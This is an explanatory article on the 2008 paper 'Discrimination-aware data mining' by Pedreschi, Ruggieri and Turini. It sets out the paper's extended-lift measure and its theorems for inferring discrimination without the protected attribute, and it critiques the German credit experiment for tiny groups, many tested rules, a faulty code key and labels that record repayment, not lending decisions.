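# "Discrimination-aware data mining" (2008), by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini

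## What problem did the 2008 paper set out to solve?

*Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, examines how data mining, the automatic search of large collections of records for patterns, can lead to unfair treatment of people. The three University of Pisa computer scientists presented the paper in August 2008 at KDD, a leading data mining conference. Their main claim is that mined rules can discriminate against legally protected groups when an organisation uses the rules to approve credit or benefits, and that removing attributes such as race or sex from the records does not guarantee against this. Someone with outside information, such as census figures, may be able to connect a harmless-looking rule to a protected group. The paper presents a measure of the disadvantage, a theorem for data that lack the protected attribute, and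 a test on German credit records.

*Generalized discrimination discovery on semi-structured data supported by ontology* (Luong, 2011), a doctoral thesis that Turini and Ruggieri supervised, lists a Pisa technical report from September 2007 with the same title as the 2008 paper. After the conference, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini extended the nine-page paper into a 40-page journal article, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, published in ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data in May 2010. The article adds a second theorem, for two-valued attributes such as sex, along with loan records from another bank, a closer analysis of the German data and estimates of computing cost. It also restates what the method is for.

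### Direct and indirect discrimination

Anti-discrimination law forbids treating people unfavourably because of specified traits. Ruggieri and colleagues list the traits in United States federal law as race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, marital status, age and pregnancy. The federal prohibitions cover credit, housing, hiring and pay. People who share one of these traits form a protected group.

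According to Luong, European Union law distinguishes two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably on a forbidden ground than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. A job advertisement that reads "No immigrant!" is a clear example. Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Luong's example is a company that requires native French speakers for jobs unconnected with the media, and so keeps immigrants from applying. The law allows the company to defend such a requirement by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

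Redlining is the best-known form of indirect discrimination in lending. A lender refuses credit to the residents of a neighbourhood, most of whom belong to one ethnic minority, without having to mention ethnicity. The name comes from the red ink that marked such districts on American lending maps. The 2010 article gives the example of a mined rule that people in New York's postal district 10451 rarely get credit. On its own, the rule might reflect low incomes or other factors. Once census data show that most people in the district are black, the article treats the rule as equivalent to one against the district's black residents, which it calls "definitively discriminatory".

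A mined pattern can be evidence from which to start a legal argument, but a court would need much more to find discrimination. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini define indirect discrimination by its disproportionate burden, intended or not, without considering the lender's justification. They partly addressed this in 2009, with an example reproduced in *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. An employer in New York turns down 58% of the women who apply. But 91% of those women cannot drive a truck, and the employer turns down 81% of all applicants who cannot. If the job is driving trucks, the missing skill may account for most of the refusals.

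### Rules, support and confidence

The patterns in question are classification rules: if-then statements whose outcome is a class, such as "refused" or "bad credit". Two numbers describe each rule. Its support is the share of all records that fit the whole rule, condition and outcome together. Its confidence is the share of the records meeting the condition that also have the outcome. In symbols, for a rule X → Y,

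confidence(X → Y) = support(X and Y) / support(X).

Take an invented bank with 200 loan applications, 100 from women and 100 from men. The bank refused 40 of them. Four rules from its records, all with the outcome "refused", look like this:

| Condition | Applications meeting it | Refused | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 100 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Man | 100 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
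| Car loan | 40 | 12 | 6% | 30% |
| Woman over 50, car loan | 10 | 8 | 4% | 80% |

Mining software produces large numbers of such rules. The analyst sets a minimum support, and the program lists every combination of attributes that enough records share, so nobody has to suspect a pattern beforehand.

Finding patterns in past records can help a bank predict who will repay, but it can also perpetuate discrimination. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of employers who keep pregnant women out of certain jobs. The employers' records will show a strong association between pregnancy and rejection, and a program will learn this old prejudice as a general rule. Possibly no one will notice, since the rule may be buried in a larger model.

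### Two difficulties in finding discrimination

The invented bank refused 80% of women over 50 who wanted a car loan, compared with 30% of all car loan applicants. The paper's measure, extended lift, is the ratio of those two rates. An auditor who compared only the overall refusal rates for women and men would miss this disparity, because both were 20%. The rate for women was that low because the bank refused only 12 of the other 90 women.

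The first of two difficulties that Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini name in their 2010 article is that discrimination may occur only in a narrow context, meaning a particular combination of circumstances such as the purpose of the loan, the applicant's savings and the length of employment. Their example is older women seeking car loans. Ordinary statistics can test a context that somebody already suspects, but the three researchers complained that analysts had no tool for finding the contexts in the first place. Even ten yes/no attributes, each of which may be yes, no or absent from the condition, give 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible contexts.

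Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael (2016), in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases*, a University of Southampton report on automated discrimination, cite a similar worry about banks, that one branch may turn away a local minority while the decisions of all the other branches hide the evidence. They also recount a case in which the totals suggested discrimination that a closer look did not find. In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female ones. When the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues took account of the departments to which people had applied, they found a small gap in favour of women instead.

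A search through tens of thousands of contexts will find some that look lopsided by chance, and the 80% in the table is based on only ten applications. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini dealt with statistical significance only in a follow-up, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009).

The second difficulty is that the records often lack the attribute needed to detect discrimination. A bank may not know its customers' race, and may have no right to ask. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini assumed this from the start, which Calders (2008) counted among the paper's main strengths in *Research Activities During Visit of 22/9—3/10 at CNR, Pisa*, a report on a stay with the Pisa group a month after the conference. An auditor who wants to know whether such a bank treats black applicants worse must reason from the other columns and from background knowledge such as a census.

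### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A lender might try to prevent this by removing sex, age and race from the data before mining. That does stop a program from producing rules that name a protected group, but Pedreschi and colleagues call it a "naive approach", and the invented bank shows why. Suppose the bank deletes sex and age but keeps source of income. Suppose also that nine of the ten older women who applied for a car loan live on a widow's pension, including all eight who were refused, and that no other car-loan applicant does. The program will now find the rule "car loan and widow's pension, then refused", with a confidence of 8 out of 9, or 89%. This rule picks out nearly the same people as before, but looks less discriminatory because it doesn't mention sex or age.

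Deleting the sensitive attribute leaves the refusals in the data as the outcome that the program learns to predict, and any attribute correlated with the deleted one can take its place. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) reached the same conclusion about other kinds of model. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, they warn that standard learning methods may produce biased classifiers even after the sensitive attribute is removed from the training data.

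A real precedent was the computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants. By 1982 it did all of the initial screening. The application forms did not record ethnicity, but Staab and colleagues write that the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth, and that women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson, writing at the time, observed that the program had introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system.

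Deleting the attribute also makes auditing harder, because the auditor needs it to compare groups. Ruggieri and colleagues draw a parallel with privacy research, where removing names from a data set does not stop an outsider with other sources from identifying the people in it. An auditor can similarly use other sources to infer the deleted attribute, though in this case the inference is welcome.

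### Discovery and prevention

The 2010 article separates two tasks that follow from this. Discrimination discovery means finding discriminatory decisions, made by people or machines, in past records. Discrimination prevention means training a classifier, a program that assigns new cases to classes, so that it does not repeat the discrimination in its training data. Regulators and internal auditors need discovery, while prevention is for whoever builds the model, who can alter the training records, change the learning algorithm, or correct the finished model. Discovery methods can then check whether the resulting classifier decides fairly.

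The abstract of the 2008 paper does not distinguish between discovering discrimination and preventing it. Pedreschi and colleagues begin with mined rules "when used for decision tasks such as benefit or credit approval", then show how hard it is to guarantee that such rules do not discriminate. This concerns future decisions, so it is closer to prevention. In the abstract of the 2010 article, they start instead with "discovering discrimination through data mining in a dataset of historical decision records". They list having "clarified the problem of discrimination discovery" among the additions in this longer version.

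The description of the 2008 paper as a way to discover discrimination became explicit partly in retrospect, but it predates 2010. Calders, a computer scientist at Eindhoven whose group was working on unbiased classifiers, had already described the paper as a way to identify discriminatory guidelines that past decision makers had followed, and he distinguished it from the Eindhoven work for that reason. The 2009 abstract by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini covers both finding patterns "hidden in the historical data" and correcting discriminatory rules. Descriptions still varied in 2011, when Luong classified the Pisa papers of 2007 to 2009 as work on correcting finished models, with a diagram of discrimination "control", but introduced them in the same chapter as studies that concentrate on revealing discrimination.

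A mined rule has two uses. A rule extracted from last year's loans describes what the bank did, and it becomes the bank's policy when the bank applies it to the next applicant. A test that flags the rule as discriminatory works the same way in both cases.

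## How does the method measure discrimination, with and without the protected attribute?

To define extended lift, Ruggieri and colleagues write a rule about a protected group as A,B → C, where A names the group, B is the context and C is the outcome. Dropping A leaves the base rule, B → C, which covers everyone in the context, including the group. Extended lift is the ratio of the two confidences (conf for short):

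extended lift = conf(A,B → C) / conf(B → C)

In the 2010 article's New York example, 25% of the city's residents in a bank's records are in the class "bad credit", compared with 75% of its black residents. The extended lift is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so black residents in the records are three times as likely to have bad credit as residents overall.

The analyst decides beforehand which groups A may name. A group can combine several traits, because people may be disadvantaged by a combination of traits but not by any one of them alone. Ruggieri and colleagues compare this to the superstition about black cats crossing one's path, which is not about cats in general or the colour black. They call a rule that names a listed group potentially discriminatory (PD), and any other rule potentially non-discriminatory (PND). The program extracts both kinds, looks up the base rule for each PD rule, and divides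 the PD rule's confidence by the base rule's.

### Choosing the threshold

The method labels a PD rule discriminatory only if its extended lift is at least α, a threshold the analyst sets. With α = 3, the New York rule only just meets the threshold. The MPI-SWS lecture slides count a rule exactly at α as acceptable, yet they still class this rule as discriminatory.

Pedreschi and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but the laws they cite only forbid treating a group "less favorably" and set no threshold. The analyst therefore has to choose α, and the choice greatly affects the result. At α = 3, for example, a group can be refused at twice the average rate without the method counting it as discrimination.

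US courts do set a threshold for a related ratio, as Žliobaitė (2015) explains in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*. They deem decisions discriminatory if the protected group's rate of positive outcomes is below 80% of the general group's. This threshold doesn't correspond to any single value of α. Suppose one bank accepts 40% of women and 50% of men, and another accepts 72% of women and 90% of men. Both are exactly at the 80% threshold. If each bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants, the extended lift for refusing women is 60/55, or 1.09, at the first bank and 28/19, or 1.47, at the second.

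### Decisions with two outcomes

When a decision has only two outcomes, the size of the ratio depends on which of them the analyst looks at. The 2010 article takes an example from the German credit data: people who wanted a loan for a used car and had no checking account. Among the women whom the data list as divorced, separated or married, 84.6% had good credit, compared with 96.3% of everyone in the context. The extended lift is 0.88, which looks mild. But 15.4% of these women had bad credit, compared with 3.7% of everyone, and that ratio is about 4.15. (The 15.4% is two women out of 13.)

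If γ is the group's confidence for one outcome and δ is the confidence for the whole context, the ratio for that outcome is γ/δ and the ratio for the opposite outcome is (1 − γ)/(1 − δ). Both ratios describe the same decisions, but they can differ greatly. When an outcome is common, a group that receives it slightly less often than the whole context can receive the opposite outcome proportionally much more often. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini therefore define a stronger test, which compares the larger of the two ratios with α.

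The stronger test can flag rules that favour a protected group as well as rules that harm it. If a bank accepted 60% of older applicants in some context and 20% of all applicants there, the larger ratio would be 3, and the test would flag the rule even though older applicants were accepted more often. The analyst has to check which of the two ratios crossed the threshold.

### The ceiling on extended lift

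Extended lift can also be written another way:

extended lift = P(A|B,C) / P(A|B)

The lift can be written as the group's share of the people in the context who had the outcome, divided by its share of everyone in the context. A lift of 3 for refusals means the group's share of the refused is three times its share of the applicants. Ruggieri and colleagues point to this form because the question in discrimination law is often whether a group is over-represented among those denied a benefit.

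Extended lift also cannot exceed 1/P(A|B), because no group can form more than 100% of the people refused. For a group that forms 80% of the context, the maximum is 1/0.8 = 1.25, even if the bank refuses only members of that group. With α = 3, the basic test can never flag the refusals of a group that makes up more than a third of the context. Ruggieri and colleagues derive this limit in one of their appendix proofs, as a step toward a looser limit that depends on the minimum support.

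The ceiling exists because the base rate includes the group itself: the larger the group, the more it pulls the average towards its own rate. The New York figures show how much this can conceal. Keep the two rates at 75% and 25%, read bad credit as refusal, and vary the share of applicants who are black:

| Black share of applicants | Refusal rate of all other applicants | Extended lift | Black rate divided by the others' rate |
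|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.4% | 3 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 8.3% | 3 | 9 |
| One third | 0% | 3 | No finite value |

In the last row the bank refuses nobody but black applicants, and the extended lift is the same as in the first.

### Comparing the group with everyone else

In 2009, Pedreschi and colleagues introduced a collection of measures based on a table with four cells, which count the protected and unprotected people who did and did not get the benefit. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) later compared several of them in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*. With p1 as the refusal rate of the protected group and p2 as that of everyone else in the context, the main alternatives are:

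- risk difference, p1 − p2, which the three authors find in UK law;
- risk ratio, p1/p2, which they associate with the EU Court of Justice;
- relative chance, (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which compares acceptance rates and which US courts mainly use;
- odds ratio, the risk ratio divided by the relative chance.

All of these measures give the same result as extended lift on whether a group does worse than others in a given context. But they rank the contexts differently, which matters because an analyst with limited time will only investigate the rules at the top of the list. Pedreschi and colleagues ranked rules from the German credit data by risk ratio, which compares a group with everyone else in the context, and by extended lift, which compares it with everyone in the context, including the group itself. The two lists of the top 1,000 rules had little overlap. The highest risk ratio was 9.515,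 while the highest extended lift was 1.808.

Žliobaitė objects to all ratio measures. In simulations with a known amount of discrimination, they grew very quickly when positive outcomes were rare, and could indicate serious discrimination where there was almost none. Extended lift was steadier than the odds ratio or the ratio of acceptance rates, but it could also exaggerate discrimination when almost everyone or almost no one got the positive outcome. Žliobaitė recommends using differences instead, preferably divided by the largest difference possible given the overall rate of positive outcomes.

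A difference also avoids the two-outcome problem. In the used-car example, the gap between the women and everyone in the context is 11.7 percentage points whether the analyst looks at good credit or bad. But if a group's refusal rate is 2% and everyone else's is 0.5%, the difference is only 1.5 percentage points, although the group's members are four times as likely to be refused a loan. Neither kind of measure is right for every case, and an auditor would do well to report the underlying rates too.

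Ruggieri and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier data mining system, 4ft-Miner, could already run a check equivalent to extended lift. Rauch and Simunek described the system in 2001 and used it on loan data. One of its operators finds rules for which an outcome is at least 1 + p times as common in a group as in the whole context, so setting p to 2 is the same as setting α to 3. Unlike the Pisa procedure, 4ft-Miner had users specify whole attributes instead of particular combinations of values. It also used a more general search, whereas the Pisa procedure could build on fast existing programs for finding frequent combinations. The Pisa group's main addition to the ratio was to interpret it as a measure of the burden on a legally protected group.

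### When the protected attribute is missing

Without a column for race, nobody can calculate conf(A,B → C) directly. The abstract of the 2008 paper announces "a formal result" by which Pedreschi and colleagues use background knowledge to relate apparently safe rules to discriminatory ones. The 2010 article states the theorem in full and applies it to New York's postal district 10451. It uses these symbols:

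| Symbol | Meaning | New York example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The protected group | Black residents of district 10451 |
| B | The context | New York City |
| C | The outcome | Bad credit |
| D | A recorded attribute linked to the group | Living in district 10451 |
| γ | conf(D,B → C), from the bank's records | 95% |
| δ | conf(B → C), from the bank's records | 25% |
| β1 | A lower limit on conf(A,B → D), the share of the group that has D | 100% |
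| β2 | A lower limit on conf(D,B → A), the share of people with D who are in the group | 80% |

The theorem gives a minimum for the confidence that the auditor cannot observe:

conf(A,B → C) ≥ (β1/β2)(β2 + γ − 1)

Dividing this minimum by δ gives a minimum for the extended lift. If β2 + γ is 1 or less, the minimum is zero or negative and therefore uninformative.

An example with 100 credit applicants from the district shows why the formula works. Eighty are black, and the bank refused 95 of the 100, so it accepted five. Even if all five were black, the bank refused at least 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 93.75%. That is 3.75 times the city's average of 25%.

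The formula follows the same steps. The term β2 + γ − 1 is the smallest possible share of the district that is both in the group and refused, here 0.8 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. Dividing by β2 turns this into a share of the district's black residents. Multiplying by β1 accounts for members of the group without attribute D by assuming that the bank refused none of them, which is the worst case for the auditor.

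In this example β1 is 100% only because the article defines group A as "black and living in 10451", so everyone in the group lives in 10451. The auditor therefore needs just one census figure, β2. Ruggieri and colleagues note that the conclusion would be different for all black New Yorkers, since they live in many neighbourhoods. If one in ten of the city's black applicants lived in the district, β1 would be 10%, and the theorem would guarantee only that the bank refused at least 9.4% of black applicants. That is far below the city average, so it would not show any burden. The lift for black New Yorkers as a whole would reach 3 only if 80% of them lived in this district.

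### What the redlining example proves

The same 100 applicants include 20 who are not black, called white here for simplicity. If the bank refused all 80 black applicants, it refused 15 of the 20 white ones, or 75%. If it refused only 75 black applicants, it refused all 20 white ones. The white refusal rate can therefore be anything from 75% to 100%, and the bank may have refused black applicants more often than white ones, less often, or at the same rate.

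The example shows that the bank refuses the district's black residents at a rate at least 3.75 times the city's average, but not that it refuses them because they are black. By the same reasoning, the white residents have a lift of at least 3, and the method would have flagged them too at α = 3 if the analyst had listed them as a protected group. A high enough refusal rate in the district gives almost any group there a high lift. If only 10% of the district's applicants were black, the bank would still have refused at least half of them, twice the city's average rate.

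Equal treatment within the district does not clear the bank of discrimination, because redlining, as Žliobaitė notes, treats people in the same neighbourhood alike whatever their race. Evidence of harm to black applicants has to come from the whole city, and the auditor needs to know how many of them live in the district to find it. The article's choice of A removes the question of how many do.

The inference also combines two populations, since the bank's records cover people who applied for credit, whereas a census covers everyone who lives in the area. The theorem needs the black share of the applicants, which may differ from the black share of the residents if, for instance, some people don't apply because they expect a refusal. In the New York example, the refusal rate is so high that the guaranteed rate would still be 90% if only half the applicants were black. With a refusal rate of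 60%, the same gap between applicants and residents would lower the guaranteed rate from 50% to 20%, which is below the city average.

The method allows for some uncertainty, since β1 and β2 are lower limits and a cautious auditor can enter low figures. But setting β2 too low can greatly weaken the guarantee. In one example from the German credit data, the true ratio was 3.37 and the theorem guaranteed at least 3.19. Reducing β2 from 95% to 90% lowered the guarantee to 1.93, while a similar reduction in β1 lowered it only to 3.03. An auditor therefore gains most from precise figures on who lives in the district, or more generally on who has attribute D.

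### The second theorem, for two-valued attributes

The first theorem does not apply when D is the opposite of A. Suppose an auditor has rules about men and wants to measure discrimination against women. No man belongs to the protected group, so β2 must be zero, and the formula divides by it. The second theorem in the 2010 article covers this case.

It relies on the fact that an overall rate is a weighted average. If the auditor knows the rate for everyone in the context (δ), the rate for people outside the group (γ, in this theorem) and the group's share of the context (β), the group's own rate follows exactly:

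conf(A,B → C) = γ + (δ − γ)/β

In the article's example, half of the people in one context are foreign workers. All the national workers have good credit, as do 90% of the people overall. The foreign workers' rate of good credit must then be 1 + (0.9 − 1)/0.5 = 80%, so 20% of them have bad credit, twice the 10% rate for the whole context.

If the auditor knows only that the foreign share is between 49.5% and 50.5%, the article's version of the theorem guarantees a ratio of 1.62. This figure is lower than necessary because the formula uses the lower share in one term and the higher share in another, although the real share can have only one value. Using 50.5% throughout raises it to 1.98, so an uncertainty of half a percentage point barely weakens the guarantee.

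### What "direct" and "indirect" mean here

Ruggieri and colleagues treat calculating extended lift from recorded groups as the analysis of direct discrimination, and using background knowledge as the analysis of indirect discrimination. Their distinction depends on whether the dataset contains the protected attribute, while the legal one depends on what the decision maker did.

The method can label discrimination as direct when the law would call it indirect, and vice versa. If a bank refuses everyone in a postal district, it is applying a neutral rule, so any discrimination is indirect in the legal sense. But if the bank's records include race, the auditor may find a rule such as "black and living in New York, then refused", which the method treats as direct discrimination. A loan officer who rejects applicants because they are black is discriminating directly in the legal sense, but if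 the bank records applicants' addresses and not their race, the auditor can detect this only through the indirect analysis. The method's labels depend on what the auditor's data include, so a lawyer would have to classify the conduct separately.

Žliobaitė's survey lists extended lift among the measures of indirect discrimination because it compares rates between groups. The survey's test for direct discrimination is whether two people who differ only in the protected trait would get the same decision. Extended lift comes closer to this test as the context becomes more specific, but it holds constant only the attributes in the context. The mining program also reports contexts because their outcomes are lopsided, whether or not the people in them are equally qualified. Žliobaitė advises analysts to divide people into segments with similar qualifications first, then measure the disparity within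 each segment. This requires someone to decide, and defend, which qualifications count.

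## What did the credit experiment find, and can the data support it?

In the 2008 paper, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini tried their method on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan records from a bank in southern Germany. The figures below come from the 2010 article.

Each record describes one borrower's savings, job, property, credit history and reason for borrowing, along with a few personal traits, and labels the person's credit good (700 records) or bad (300). Pedreschi and colleagues flagged four groups as protected: women who are not single, people over 52, unemployed or unskilled non-residents, and foreign workers. They then mined rules at minimum supports of 1%, 0.5% and 0.3%, so at least ten, five or three people had to fit the whole rule.

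The lower the minimum, the more rules the program found and the higher the ratios went. The article's sample rules for bad credit show the same pattern:

| Group, as the article labels it | Context | Group members with bad credit | Group's bad-credit rate | Rate for the whole context | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-single women | No known savings | 13 | 27% | 17.8% | 1.52 |
| Non-single women | Skilled job held for one to four years, owns real estate | 11 | 48% | 20% | 2.39 |
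| Over 52 | In the job for one to four years, two existing credits | 5 | 100% | 27.8% | 3.60 |
| Non-single women over 52 | Wants a used car | 3 | 100% | 16.5% | 6.06 |
| Over 52 | In the job for one to four years, large savings | 2 | 100% | 11% | 9 |

The used-car rule has a support of 0.3%, so it describes about three people. The rule with a lift of 9 comes from a context of 18 people. Two of them had bad credit, and those two were the only ones over 52. The rule's support of 0.2% is below the lowest of the three minimums, so none of the three searches would have found it.

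### Hiding the protected traits

Ruggieri and colleagues tested the theorem for missing attributes by hiding the protected traits and trying to recover the ratios from the other columns. In one example, the people had a critical credit history or credit elsewhere, little in savings, no checking account and nearly three years or more at their address. Of these people, 2.7% had bad credit, but the rate was 16.7% among those aged 30 or under.

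Suppose an auditor knows that 95% of these younger people are non-single women, and that 70% of the non-single women in the context are young. The theorem then guarantees that at least 8.6% of those women had bad credit, which gives the guaranteed ratio of 3.19. The true ratio is 3.37.

That is a close result, but the auditor in this test was unusually well informed. Ruggieri and colleagues simulated the auditor's background knowledge by computing it from the columns they had hidden. At a minimum support of 1%, this gave them 2.1 million exact background rules, whereas they expected real surveys, statistics and experts to supply only thousands. With a minimum support of 0.3% and no limit on the number of items in a background rule's condition, they used the theorem to recover 390 rules with a ratio of at least 4, by the stronger test that considers both outcomes. When they limited the condition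 to three items, the highest ratio they could recover was 2.45, for two rules.

Even three items is a lot to expect from a public source. The 3.19 example needs a background rule with five: age, credit history, savings, checking account and length of residence. Few censuses would let an auditor calculate what share of the people who fit that description are women. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the mathematics of the theorem than for an outside auditor's ability to carry out indirect discovery.

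### High ratios that arise by chance

From 1,000 records, the program extracted 1.45 million PD rules at a minimum support of 1%, and 20 million at 0.3%. With so many rules, some could easily appear discriminatory by chance, even though many of them describe nearly the same people.

For the used-car rule, if 16.5% of used-car borrowers have bad credit, the chance that three of them picked at random all have it is 0.165³, or about 1 in 220. That would be fairly strong evidence if an auditor had set out to check only older women with used-car loans. But among 10,000 unrelated groups of three with the same underlying rate, about 45 would also have bad credit in all three cases. The rule with a lift of 9 has a similar weakness. If the two bad credits had fallen at random among the 18 people, the chance of their falling on the two oldest would have been 1 in 153.

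In their 2009 paper, Pedreschi and colleagues assessed the statistical significance of their discrimination measures using standard methods of inference for proportions, and validated the approach on the German data. Ruggieri and colleagues later noted that courts usually expect this kind of statistical validation, especially when a rule covers very few cases.

Such a test deals with the uncertainty in one rule at a time, and the 2009 abstract does not mention correcting for the number of rules tested. Without that correction, up to 72,500 of the 1.45 million rules would pass at the usual 5% level even if the protected groups fared no differently from anyone else. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 million rules would need a result with a chance of 1 in 400 million. This is too strict for rules that overlap so heavily, but a 1-in-220 result would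 also fail a far milder standard.

Another remedy is to require larger groups. In 2012, Pedreschi and colleagues reported a maximum extended lift of 1.808 from a search with a minimum support of 2%, or 20 people. The drop from 6.06 is consistent with the extreme ratios being mostly luck, but it doesn't prove that, since larger groups would also dilute real discrimination that affected only a few people. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini describe the top-ranked rules as "prima facie evidence", which an analyst must screen by hand.

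### The wrong code table

The other problem is that the labels in the table above are partly wrong, which statistics cannot fix. The German data store most attributes as codes, and for decades researchers relied on a faulty key. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping documented the errors, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version as *South German Credit* (2019).

The old key, hosted by the University of Iowa, defines one personal-status code as "female : divorced/separated/married". According to the corrected key, the same code also covers single men, so it doesn't show a borrower's sex. Nearly a third of the records have this code. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), for example, treats the data as loans to 310 women and 690 men, which matches the old key.

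The three "older non-single women" who wanted used cars could therefore all be single men. Ruggieri and colleagues also remark that the young people in the hidden-trait example are, "contrarily to the average case", almost all non-single women. The correction may explain this too, because a group that includes single men would naturally contain many people under 30.

The article's comparison group has the same problem. To look for favouritism, Ruggieri and colleagues reran the search with single men and people aged 42 to 52 as the groups of interest. They found fewer and weaker rules for bad credit, and slightly more and stronger ones for good credit. They suggested that this could mean lending favoured these groups. But the men who were actually single were in the group that the article had flagged as disadvantaged.

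The old key reverses the codes for foreign workers. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that it implies fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. When Ruggieri and colleagues flagged foreign workers as a protected group, they actually flagged more than 95% of the borrowers, nearly all of them German. Correcting the key reverses their worked example for the second theorem, in which foreign workers had bad credit at twice the average rate. All the foreign workers in that context actually had good credit, and the higher rate of bad credit was among everyone else.

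Fabris and colleagues consider the reversed code harmless for numerical results, because column names do not affect what a program learns. They make an exception for exploratory analysis and work that explains a model's behaviour. The exception covers rule mining, because its output consists entirely of statements about who gets bad credit.

The same coding error misled later researchers. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) reports that about 69% of foreign workers had good credit, and estimates that 84% would have had it if they had been citizens with the same characteristics. It concludes that "there may indeed be some discrimination here". With the code corrected, the 69% figure applies to people who were not foreign workers.

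### Repayment, not refusal

Even with a correct key, these records would not be evidence about the bank's decisions. According to Fabris and colleagues, the bank had approved everyone in the data for a loan, and the label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. The data therefore contain no refusals, although Ruggieri and colleagues describe them as "historical decisions on granting/denying credit". The used-car rule shows at most that three borrowers failed to keep to their contracts.

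Ruggieri and colleagues draw this distinction for the other bank in their article. Its 827 records, from a 1999 data mining contest, show whether clients repaid their loans. The researchers describe these as data on "behaviours, not decisions", with no discriminatory decision to discover. Patterns in such data can still serve as a warning. In one, older people without a credit card in high-crime districts, with loans of 30 to 42 months, had trouble repaying at 6.17 times the average rate. A bank that turned this pattern into a lending rule would be judging older applicants by their group's record, which economists call statistical discrimination. The German results can serve as the same kind of warning, but they don't show how the bank treated its applicants.

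Some of the article's interpretations fail for this reason alone. One rule covers five non-single women, again by the old key, who had recently started work and had no known property or guarantor. All five had good credit, 2.14 times the rate for their context. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that this might reflect affirmative action, but the label shows only that the five women paid their instalments.

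Repayment records can even make discrimination look like its opposite. If a bank demanded more of women than of men before lending to them, its female borrowers would tend to repay more reliably than the men. A rule miner would then find women under-represented among the bad credits, and the women the bank had unfairly turned away would not appear in the data.

### The oversampled bad loans

The data also contain far more bad credits, 300, than a normal set of loans would. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the data as a sample of actual credits "with bad credits heavily oversampled". The oversampling changes any ratio of confidences, including extended lift.

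Suppose an invented bank has made 2,000 loans, half of them to a protected group, and a researcher keeps every bad loan but only one good loan in ten:

| | All loans | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group: bad / good | 100 / 900 | 100 / 90 |
| Everyone else: bad / good | 50 / 950 | 50 / 95 |
| Bad-credit rate, protected group | 10% | 52.6% |
| Bad-credit rate, all borrowers | 7.5% | 44.8% |
| Extended lift | 1.33 | 1.18 |
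| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The odds ratio divides the protected group's odds of bad credit (100 to 900) by everyone else's (50 to 950). Removing nine in ten good loans multiplies both odds by ten, so the ratio stays the same. Extended lift changes, because its rates include the good loans in their denominators. An analyst who wanted a measure that held for both the sample and the bank's real loans should have used the odds ratio, provided that good and bad loans were sampled without regard to the protected trait.

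In the invented bank, the sampling makes the disparity look smaller. For tiny groups, the greater danger is that it creates a disparity where none exists. Suppose eight older women have used-car loans and three of them default. If the sample keeps all three bad loans and each of the five good loans has a one-in-ten chance of inclusion, the probability that no good loan appears is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The data would then show three women, all with bad credit, and the odds ratio could not correct for the missing borrowers.

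### What the experiment still supports

Most of this does not affect the arithmetic. Renaming a column does not change how many records share a code, so the lifts correctly describe the 1,000 records. The guarantee of 3.19 is also below the true 3.37, regardless of who the people in the example were. The experiment also shows that an ordinary desktop computer of the time could search millions of combinations in minutes, which matters for a method whose main advantage is finding contexts that nobody suspected.

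The data do not support the experiment's findings about people. They cannot support any statement about women, and the statements about foreign workers apply to the wrong group. Age is recorded as a plain number, with no code to interpret, so the rules about people over 52 do concern older borrowers. But those rules cover only five people and two people, and they describe repayment, while nothing in the data can show whether the bank discriminated.

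Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini could hardly have known about the coding errors in 2008, eleven years before the correction, but they could see the tiny groups and the millions of rules.

### How the data became a benchmark

Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that the German data was the third most popular dataset, with 35 uses. Adult, a set of US census records, had 118, and COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records from Florida, had 81. They write that the three became standard benchmarks "probably" because of their use in seminal works and influential articles, and they list the 2008 paper among the seminal works. This is a guess about motives, but a plausible one, because using the same dataset as an early paper lets later researchers compare their results with it.

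Most studies that used the credit data examined discrimination by sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) states that sex was the protected attribute in all studies of the data, and it also splits the personal-status column into sex and marital status. Fabris and colleagues warn that any experiment claiming to extract sex from these records is "noisy at best".

Researchers were still doing so in 2026. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) sorted the personal-status codes into male and female to compare lending policies, and described the records as credit applications. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses gender as the sensitive attribute, and *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses sex, citing European and German equality law. *FairLint-DL* (2026) tests for age and sex. *Statistical and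 Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses foreign-worker status as well as sex, so it includes both miscoded traits.

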